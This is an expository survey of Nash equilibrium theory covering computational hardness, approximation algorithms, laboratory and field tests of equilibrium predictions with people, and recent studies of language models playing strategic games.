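In a network of one-way streets, suppose each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. A driver who starts at a junction with a street out but none in must eventually reach a dead end, because returning to an earlier junction would require an extra street into it. But if the network has more junctions than there are atoms in the universe, following the streets will not lead the driver to that dead end in any practical amount of time.

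PPAD is the class of problems that amount to finding an end of such a network when one can quickly look up the streets at any junction. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players, meaning it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. A method that always found an equilibrium in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size of the game) could be used to solve every other PPAD problem in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes PPAD-hardness as strong evidence, though not proof, that no such method exists.

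Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a profile in which nobody can gain more than ε by switching. A simple method guarantees an ε of 1/2 for two players:

1. Pick any strategy for the row player.
2. Find the column player's best response to it.
3. Find the row player's best response to that.
4. Let the row player toss a coin between his two strategies, while the column player keeps to hers.

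The row player then plays a best response with probability 1/2, and the column player's strategy is a best response to what the row player does the other half of the time. Neither can therefore gain more than 1/2 by switching strategies.

Better methods brought the figure down to 0.3393 in the 2000s and, after fifteen years without progress, to 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* lowered it to about 0.3095. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) also gets below 1/3 for games that treat the two players alike, and guarantees that both use the same strategy.

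These worst-case guarantees are loose as predictions of behaviour, because a player who could gain 30% of the payoff range by switching strategies has a strong reason to switch. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, both drivers yielding in Chicken is a 0.14-approximate equilibrium, since either could gain 1 out of an original range of 7. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a 0.4-approximate equilibrium.

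For any fixed ε above zero, known methods can find an ε-approximate equilibrium in about *n*^(log *n*) steps, where *n* is the number of strategies. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than trying every combination. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that for some small ε, no method can be much faster if PPAD problems need exponential time.

The problem gets harder with more players. The standard guarantee for *k* players is 1 − 1/*k*, which approaches 1 as *k* grows, and a guarantee of 1 is worthless. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, under the same assumption as Rubinstein's, that for every ε below 1 there is some number of players at which polynomial time is not enough to guarantee ε. This holds even if the method may leave any fixed share of the players, short of all of them, arbitrarily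 dissatisfied. Recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report refutations of a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis for logic puzzles, but Deng and colleagues note that the reported time savings are too small to contradict the version for PPAD.

The computational difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium also limits learning. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if players could quickly compute each step of a rule that always converges to a Nash equilibrium, then every PPAD problem would be easy to solve. They proved this for two families of rules, including the one that moves directly toward an equilibrium. The general conjecture remains unproven because a rule with easy steps might still need exponentially many of them.

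These results should not worry an analyst with a small payoff table, which a computer can solve at once. Linear programming can also solve large two-player zero-sum games and find correlated equilibria. But the results weaken the claim that participants in a large market or network must be at a Nash equilibrium when nobody can explain how they would have found it.

### Advising one player

Holt and Roth's consultant advises every player at once. If a consultant advises only one player, the opponent may have received different advice or none. The table gives a driver's expected payoffs in Chicken.

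| Driver's strategy | Other yields | Other dares | Other yields with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Dare | 7 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Yield with probability 2/3 | 6.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

A driver who plays the mixed equilibrium strategy earns only 4/3 on average against an opponent who always dares, while yielding guarantees at least 2. Yielding is the driver's maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff, and 2 is his security level. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare guarantees 7.

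A Nash equilibrium gives each player at least his security level, but only if the others play their parts in the same equilibrium. As Hargreaves Heap and Seven emphasise, players who aim at different equilibria can all end up below that level. For example, two drivers who both dare get 0. A maximin strategy secures a player's security level whatever the other player does. He needs to know only his own payoffs to find one, and linear programming does this quickly in two-player games.

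Players who play safe can get more than the payoff they are guaranteed. Two cautious drivers both yield and get 6 each, which is more than they get in the mixed equilibrium and more than the average of 4.5 in either pure equilibrium. In some of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's games where playing safe beats equilibrium play, a maximin player who meets an equilibrium player also does at least as well as his opponent. If each type is equally likely to meet its own kind, the maximin players get more on average. In one comparison, a few maximin players could invade a population of equilibrium players, but a few equilibrium players could not invade a population of maximin players. These are selected examples, and the Stag Hunt is a counterexample to any general rule, because two hunters who play safe get 7 each when they could have had 9.

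In some games, a player can follow equilibrium advice without predicting what the opponent will do. Defecting in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma is best against any opponent, and an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is also a maximin strategy. In other games, a player with good evidence about the opponent should respond to that evidence. In Chicken, a driver who is confident that the other yields nine times out of ten expects 6.3 from daring and 5.6 from yielding. If he dares and the other driver in fact always dares, he gets 0 instead of the 2 he would have got by yielding.

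## Testing equilibrium predictions on people

Good advice to a player depends on an accurate prediction of what the other players will do. Experimenters have tested the predictions of equilibrium theory since Flood and Dresher's trial in January 1950. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, explains that Flood and Dresher expected the trial to be a demanding test because equilibrium play earned much less than cooperation.

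The players were the economist Armen Alchian and his Rand colleague John Williams, according to TOTM's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners' Dilemma*. They played this game 100 times, with payoffs in pennies, and communicated only through their choices.

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

In equilibrium both defect in every round, which would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, earning 40 and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against equilibrium. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory.

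Nash replied that the two men had played one long game, not 100 short ones. Defecting throughout was still its only exact equilibrium. But if each man cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good, Alchian's best response is to defect only in the last round, which adds half a cent to his 50 cents. Williams could add one cent to his dollar in the same way. These strategies are therefore very nearly an equilibrium, and without a known last round they can be an exact one. Nash expected players to behave roughly like this, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end", but he was surprised by how much money they had wasted. He suggested removing the link between rounds by rotating the opponents and hiding all choices until the end.

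Flood and Dresher published Nash's reply but kept their interpretation. Nash was right about the design. According to a second-hand account by Barkley Rosser on Econlib (2013), cooperation broke down just before the end, as Nash would have expected. Two players are too few to support firm conclusions, but later experimenters ran both kinds of test on thousands of people.

### Cooperation between strangers

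Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 162 students and 160 online workers each play eight games. Participants learned the others' choices only at the end, when one randomly chosen game determined their payment. The students earned about £4.79 on average and the workers $5. Another 1,609 online workers played one game each and earned about $3.13.

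Players who care only about their own money should never cooperate in these games. Cooperation rates ranged from 28% to 49% among the students, from 40% to 60% among the workers who played eight games, and from 47% to 64% among those who played one.

The size of the payoffs also mattered, although it shouldn't affect a player who always defects. Mutual cooperation earned 500 points in every game, while mutual defection earned 200 in half of them and 400 in the rest. These cooperation rates are averages over the games.

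| Payoff from mutual defection | Students | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| 400 | 32% | 46% | 52% |

In experiments by Gächter and colleagues, people cooperated more when they had more to gain from mutual cooperation. A higher temptation to defect reduced cooperation only among people who saw several games, and the loss from cooperating with a defector had no clear effect. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, had found that this loss best explained the variation in cooperation across one-shot games, based on 96 studies with over 3,500 participants. When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data using only the 36 games in which mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff, the effect largely disappeared. That sample is small, but their own experiments are better evidence for games of this type because they varied each incentive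 separately.

### The chance of another round

In experiments on indefinitely repeated games, a random draw after each round determines whether the same pair plays again. The chance of continuing acts as the discount factor. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies. Participants played a series of matches, each with one or more rounds against the same partner.

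The table shows their estimates of first-round cooperation for a Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to the one used here, except that the payoff from defecting alone is 4 instead of 5.

| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round, but experienced players respond strongly. This explains why early experiments, in which people played a single match, found only weak effects.

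Equilibrium theory correctly predicts that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium. Across all the games in the pool, by the seventh match, 49% of players cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it could not. Dal Bó and Fréchette had concluded in an earlier paper, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, that cooperation arises with experience only if it is a possible equilibrium action.

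People may not cooperate much even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation was an equilibrium in two treatments that each had an 87.5% chance of another round. People cooperated 86% of the time in one but about a third of the time in the other, where they lost roughly ten times as much by cooperating with a defector.

The difference depends on how sure a player has to be that the other will cooperate. Suppose a player in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. If the discount factor is 0.6, cooperating gains him 1 in total against a partner with the same cooperative strategy and loses him 1 against a constant defector, so he should cooperate only if he thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 1/2. If the discount factor is 0.9, he gains 16 or loses 1, so a chance of 1/17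 is enough. In the pooled data, players who needed a chance above 1/2 cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games, and cooperation became common only when a small chance was enough.

Equilibrium theory predicts that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma will never cooperate if they know which round is the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with New York University undergraduates. The students played 20 or 30 matches of four or eight rounds each, changed partners after every match, and earned between $12.29 and $34.70.

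In the eight-round game with the milder temptation, first-round cooperation rose with experience to nearly 90%, while last-round cooperation fell towards zero. Players gradually learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect. The best response to someone who plans to defect from round seven is to defect from round six, so defection began slightly earlier as the matches went on. Backward induction should work this way, but the process was so slow that defection had not spread back to the first round after 30 matches. In simulations of players who learn at the estimated speed, some cooperation could survive much longer.

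Difficulty reasoning back from the end was also not the only reason people cooperated in long games. When Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that made cooperation equally risky in a four-round and an eight-round game, people cooperated in the first round about equally often in both.

### Groups that slide to the worst equilibrium

The Prisoner's Dilemma sets efficiency against equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, removed that conflict. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a number from 1 to 7, which one can think of as effort on a joint project that goes as well as its laziest member allows. Each player's payoff in dollars was

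0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

If everyone picks the same number, no player gains by changing theirs alone, so there are seven pure equilibria. The payoff rises from $0.70 each when all choose 1 to $1.30 each when all choose 7, so every player prefers the higher equilibria.

Many players started high, but within a few rounds the lowest choice in every group was 1. By the tenth round, most players were choosing 1. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and most settled on 7.

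Group size matters so much because a larger group is less likely to choose 7 unanimously. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose 7 independently with the same probability, and 1 otherwise. Choosing 1 guarantees $0.70. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others do the same and $0.10 if anyone does not, so it is better only if the chance of unanimity is above 1/2. For that, the probability that each of the others chooses 7 must be above 50% with one partner and above about 95% with 14.

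Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes such patterns to players' uncertainty about each other, which traditional ways of narrowing down equilibria do not capture. The results agree with Nash's theory in that groups moved towards one of the seven equilibria, all of which are strict. But a prediction that people would find the efficient equilibrium would have been badly wrong.

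### Changing a payoff that should not matter

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) studied games that people played only once. For each type of game, they found payoffs for which behaviour fitted the equilibrium prediction well. When they changed a payoff, behaviour no longer fitted the prediction well.

One of their games is a version of Matching Pennies, with payoffs in cents.

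| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, both players choose each strategy half the time. In the experiment, 48% of row players chose Top. Goeree and Holt then changed the row player's payoff for Top and Left from 80 to 320, and later to 44. The column player's payoffs stayed the same, so by the indifference rule the row player should still choose Top half the time.

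| Row player's payoff from Top and Left | Top: predicted | Top: observed | Left: predicted | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players followed their own payoffs, as most people would expect. The column players' choices were close to the prediction, but this doesn't show they were playing an equilibrium, because Right was the best response when so many row players chose Top in the 320 version. Someone who checked only the column players' choices would have missed that the prediction failed for the row players.

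### Mixing on the pitch and in the laboratory

Penalty kicks are a better setting for mixed strategies, since professional players know the game, care about the result and have opposed interests. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties from professional football for *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). The table gives the chance of a goal. A kicker's natural side is the one they shoot to more easily.

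| | Goalkeeper covers weaker side | Goalkeeper covers natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kick to natural side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The indifference rule predicts that kickers choose their weaker side 38.5% of the time and goalkeepers cover it 42.0% of the time. The actual figures were 40.0% and 42.3%.

In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders found a similar pattern in ten professional tennis matches. Servers won about equally often whether they served to the receiver's left or right. But they switched sides more often than a random sequence would, which an observant receiver could have exploited.

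Laboratory players show the same weakness more strongly. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs played a card game 105 times for five cents a hand. The overall frequencies of their choices were close to equilibrium, but James Brown and Robert Rosenthal showed in 1990 that individual players' choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. Researchers disagree about whether professionals' skill carries over to the laboratory. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that footballers played close to equilibrium in unfamiliar card games, whereas Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found in 2010 that professional poker, bridge and football players did not. The field results therefore support equilibrium for experts in their own game, but are little evidence of how novices will mix their strategies.

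### Noise, limited reasoning and learning

One explanation for these departures is that people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Holt and Roth describe this theory, quantal response equilibrium, as a generalisation of Nash equilibrium. In the usual version, a player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to exp(*u*/*m*), where *u* is that strategy's expected payoff given the others' actual, noisy behaviour and *m* measures the noise. As *m* approaches zero, the predictions approach a Nash equilibrium.

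In the version of Matching Pennies where the row player wins 3 for two heads, the row player shows heads 50% of the time and the column player 33% in the Nash equilibrium. In the quantal response equilibrium with *m* equal to 1, they show heads about 60% and 40% of the time. The row player favours heads, which can win him the larger prize, as Goeree and Holt's row players did.

But random errors can't fully explain the results. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, players who want only money and make such errors should still cooperate less than half the time. The online workers who each played only one game cooperated more than half the time in six of the eight games.

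Goeree and Holt's version with a payoff of 44 raises a different problem, because players made the costlier mistake more often. That should not happen if everyone is equally prone to error. Given the other side's choices, choosing Right cost a column player about 34 cents on average, and 20% did it. Choosing Top cost a row player only about 5 cents, and 8% did it.

Limited reasoning fits this case better. If row players expect the column player to choose at random, they choose Bottom, which earns them 60 on average, compared with 42 for Top. Column players have to think one step further, to see that row players will choose Bottom and that Left is the best response, so it makes sense that more of them go wrong. The same reasoning gives Top and Right when the payoff is 320. Goeree and Holt's explanation is similar, combining lopsided payoffs with noisy thinking about what others will decide.

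How far people reason seems to vary from game to game. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths, in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025), collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on the data predicted choices better than the leading behavioural theories. A simpler model they built from it implies that people become worse at choosing best responses, and at anticipating others, as games get more complex. With so many games, the result is less likely to depend on a few hand-picked ones. The study covers only people's first attempts at each game, so it doesn't show how they play after practice.

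Learning explains much of the change in behavior over a session, including the collapse of effort in large groups and the decline of cooperation when another round is unlikely. Neither learning nor limited reasoning explains why so many people cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns a player more money whatever the other player does.

### Concern for others

The obvious explanation for that cooperation is that people care what happens to the other player. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models a player who values their own money plus *w* times the other player's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with dollar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better against a defector if *w* is above 1/4 and against a cooperator if *w* is above 2/3. Between those values the game becomes Chicken, and above 2/3 the players should always cooperate.

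Other tables of monetary payoffs produce other games. In one of Gächter and colleagues' tables, defecting alone pays 600, mutual cooperation 500, mutual defection 400 and cooperating alone 40. Two players with a *w* between 0.22 and 1.8 then want to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect each other to do. Hashidate shows that this can also happen when players do not know each other's *w* but share a correct estimate of how *w* varies. Doubt about that estimate can make cooperation unravel.

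Gächter and colleagues' data fit this account fairly well. Students who rated their partner 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate were about 6 points more likely to cooperate themselves. Some may have assumed that others were like themselves, so the correlation doesn't prove that expectations drove their choices.

Weibull pointed out that when players care about each other, a table of monetary payoffs does not describe the game they are playing. Their cooperation is evidence only against the combined claim that people play equilibria and care only about money.

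### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

A more radical explanation keeps players' preferences the same but changes how they reason. In a Kantian equilibrium, which the economist John Roemer introduced in 2010, players consider whether they would gain if everyone changed strategy in the same proportion, rather than if they changed alone. At equilibrium, no player would gain from any such shared change.

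Cournot's two firms each produce 30 units in the Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that each firm considers what it would earn if both multiplied their outputs, *x* and *y*, by the same factor *a*. The first firm would earn *ax*(90 − *a*(*x* + *y*)), which is largest at *a* = 1 when *x* + *y* = 45. The second firm's profit gives the same condition. The firms therefore produce the monopoly output without a contract, and any division of the 45 units between them is a Kantian equilibrium.

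Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, study games in which each player's action either always helps or always harms the others. In these games, any Kantian equilibrium with positive actions is Pareto efficient, but which outcome is an equilibrium depends on how actions are measured. If players scale only what they do above some minimum, any efficient outcome with positive actions can be made a Kantian equilibrium by choosing suitable minimums. Sloev and Lianos suggest that countries or industries may cooperate to different degrees because they start from different minimums. This result is useful for designing minimum standards, but it is too flexible to explain behaviour unless the analyst fixes the minimums in advance.

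For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the theory predicts that a player who assumes both will choose alike should cooperate in all of Gächter and colleagues' games, whatever he expects of his partner. Only 8% of the students and 13% of the workers who played eight games always cooperated, while 25% of the students and 17% of the workers always defected. Most people changed their choice when the payoffs changed, so at most a minority can have reasoned this way.

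### Keeping the theory testable

One way to keep concern for others from being used to explain away every failed prediction is to measure that concern in a separate task and then hold it fixed. Suppose a player will give up $1 so that a stranger gets $2, but not so that the stranger gets $1.50. Her *w* is then between 1/2 and 2/3. For two such players who know this about each other, the Prisoner's Dilemma above is a game of Chicken, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium. If they keep defecting, the prediction has failed, and the experimenter can't explain the failure by adjusting *w*. This method requires people's concern for others to be stable, and Hashidate cites a 2021 study by Hedegaard, Kerschbamer, Müller and Tyran that found that it is stable across games and over time.

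Experimenters can also vary the chance of another round, which should not affect kindness. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates for experienced players, cooperation rises from 20% to 81% when that chance rises from 10.5% to 89.5% and the payoffs in each round stay the same. Someone who cooperated purely out of kindness would do so equally often in both cases, so much of the difference must come from players' interest in future rounds.

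The choice of game can help too. After their early coalition experiment, Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering advised against symmetrical games, in which players may settle on an obviously fair division. They also advised against keeping the same people together, for the reason Nash had given Flood and Dresher.

Concern for others does not change best responses if the two players' money always adds up to the same amount and *w* is below 1. In Goeree and Holt's original table the total is always 120 cents, so a player who gets *x* values the outcome at *x* + *w*(120 − *x*), which rises with *x*. Raising one payoff to 320 makes the total vary. A column player who expects Top then does better by her own values if she chooses Left, provided her *w* is above 1/7, because she gives up 40 cents and the other player gets 280 cents more. The 16% who chose Left may therefore have been generous, mistaken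 or both. In the original game, this kind of generosity could not have explained a departure from equilibrium.

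## Testing equilibrium predictions on AI language models

A language model, a program that continues text, can play a game if an experimenter describes the rules in a prompt and reads a choice from the reply. Experimenters can run thousands of these games cheaply, and they can state the model's payoffs in the prompt instead of inferring them. But the model may not pursue those payoffs. Its choices also reflect the text it was trained on, which includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

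### Similar competitors, different cooperators

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. Each prompt gave the rules in words, the number of rounds (usually ten) and the history so far, then asked the model to choose between options with neutral labels such as J and F.

The models behaved much alike in competitive and coordination games, with coordination rates ranging only from 62% to 85%. In Matching Pennies, they came close to the equilibrium mix. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they tended to bid what the object was worth to them, which is a dominant strategy.

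They differed far more in ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
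| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | Fixed strategies only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | Fixed strategies only |

The lowest and highest cooperation rates, 1.5% and 71.5%, are not comparable because nine larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, and played each combination once. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on its opponents. Comparisons among the other sixteen models are safer and still show large differences. A result for one model is a poor guide to its successor, since cooperation fell from 50% to 6% over three generations of OpenAI's Mini models and rose from 8% to 57% over three generations of Google's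 Flash models.

When players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma know which round is last, the equilibrium is to defect in every round. GPT-5 Nano came close, cooperating less than 3% of the time in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one, more than half the time up to round nine, and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation a goal in itself for this model, in which case the game's points are not its true payoffs. He adds that the model may not be inclined to reason about the end of the game.

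### Recognising a textbook game

A model may recall the answer to a famous game without being able to solve an unfamiliar one. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. The model did well on named games. They also gave it anonymous zero-sum tables of random numbers, and counted a success if, in the best of four answers, the two players' combined gain from switching strategies was less than a fifth of the payoff range. The model succeeded on 34% of tables with two strategies per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Giving every strategy equal probability would have succeeded on 18%, 4% and 4% respectively.

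Adding solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success rate on the smallest tables from 34% to 10%. But after training on solved tables with two and three strategies, it succeeded on 61% of tables with five. Some failures in such tests are formatting errors. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored almost zero, but only 8% of its answers were in the required format.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had two copies of a model play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The original prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt one feature at a time, and the table shows how often the first player cooperated.

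| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Stating the equilibrium made almost no difference, but using the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" made a large difference. The larger models' perfect cooperation was therefore more a response to those words than to the payoffs. On average, all three models moved most of the way to mutual defection when they reasoned step by step or when their partner defected.

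In 48 random games with neutral labels, the models' choice frequencies were close to an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5-72B and in none for Llama-3-70B. This measure can overstate equilibrium play, because players can match the equilibrium frequencies without being in equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, some pairs alternated between heads and tails in step, so each player showed heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but one of them won every round.

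Affonso's neutral labels remove the effect of the words, but models can still recognize the game. In sample replies, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 described choosing option J as cooperating. Nie and colleagues' random tables are a stronger safeguard against recognition. However, their results and those of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos come from small or older models, so they do not show what the strongest models of 2026 can work out.

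### Playing against a copy

The idea of one player changing strategy alone is hard to apply when both players are copies of one model with the same prompt, because whatever leads one copy to an answer will probably lead the other to the same answer.

Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks its copy will match its choice with probability *p*, whichever choice it makes. It then expects 3*p* from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting, so cooperating looks better if *p* is above 5/7. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since defecting earns more against any given choice by the copy.

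Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such matching in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* They told each of thirteen models only that its counterparts were running the same model, and asked it to maximise its own reward in a single round without communication. They rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

They scored the players' total payoff on a scale from −1, the lowest possible total, to 1, the highest. A score of 0 matches the total in the worst equilibrium in which the players use the same strategy. A high score does not always mean that the copies left equilibrium. With the payoff tables used here, two hunters who both hunt stag score 1, as do two prisoners who both stay silent, but only the hunters are in equilibrium. In Chicken, the drivers score slightly below 0 when one yields and the other dares, although that outcome is both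 an equilibrium and efficient.

In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 1.00 in five of the seven scored types. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods games and the Battle of the Sexes. The eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games that reward players for choosing different actions, several scored below −0.5, which is worse than they would have done by tossing coins. Copies that reason identically tend to choose the same action in such games.

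Results were worse in games between two teams, with four to six agents in all. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B still beat the benchmark in most types of game. With three actions, they clearly beat it only in games where each team had to reach a target number of contributors, and the other models fell below it in almost every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of cost, so the models that did best in pairs may not decline in the same way.

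*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows more directly how correlated choices can hurt a group. Nine agents running the same model divided their requests between resources, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups each agent got a different number, while in others all nine got the same number. The two conditions used the same set of prompts overall and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

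| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

The overall share of requests for the first resource was almost the same with shared and different numbers, but the requests were better distributed within each group when the numbers differed. The different numbers worked somewhat like the private signals in a correlated equilibrium, giving identical agents a reason to act differently. They did not help a third model, Haiku, which chose the first resource every time.

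### Prompts that point to the joint gain

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running Gemini Pro play a version of Cournot's production game and a game in which agents bid for shares of a resource. In the bidding game, each agent paid its bid and got a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids.

If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, each bids 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium, gets half the resource and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. This is an improvement only for the bidders, since the seller's income falls from 1 to 0.2.

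The outcome depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones. Under a third prompt, agents were told that everyone would gain if all lowered their bids by the same factor. They were also told to try bidding well below the Nash equilibrium, match low bids and punish high ones. These agents approached the Pareto frontier and settled near the highest total payoff.

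The third prompt supplied both the idea and the strategy, so its success shows that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan but doesn't show that they would find one themselves. The hint about lowering all bids together follows the same reasoning as a Kantian equilibrium.

In the production game, each firm earned *x*(15 − *x* − *y*) from its own output *x* and its rival's output *y*. Two agents started at the Nash output of 5 each and reached the joint optimum of 3.75 each by round five, which raised each agent's profit from 25 to about 28. When the experimenters made the rival produce 5.625, the agent responded by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 after the rival cut its output. Near the end of a game, agents moved back towards best responses.

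Cooperation also failed when several agents could see only the total of everyone's actions. Each agent's payoff depended on the others only through that total, so a selfish player would need nothing more to find a best response. Yao and colleagues suggest that the agents were comparing themselves with each other, which requires seeing individual actions. Agents with very different valuations played best responses instead of cooperating.

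### When repeated play approaches equilibrium

Kang (2026) proved in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that agents who learn about each other can approach a Nash equilibrium without special training. In the main model, each agent has a list of strategies that its opponents might be using and updates their probabilities after every round. It then draws one strategy from the list according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it, taking future rounds into account.

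If the list includes the opponents' true strategy, and experience eventually rules out every alternative that would call for a different response, the agent will then almost always draw a hypothesis that leads it to respond well. If this holds for every agent in an infinitely repeated game, then with probability 1 their play eventually becomes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem excludes some games without a pure equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors.

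The guarantee depends on the assumption about the list and does not cover agents who never consider the true strategy. The theorem also does not specify which equilibrium the agents approach, and in a repeated game that could be an efficient one or permanent defection.

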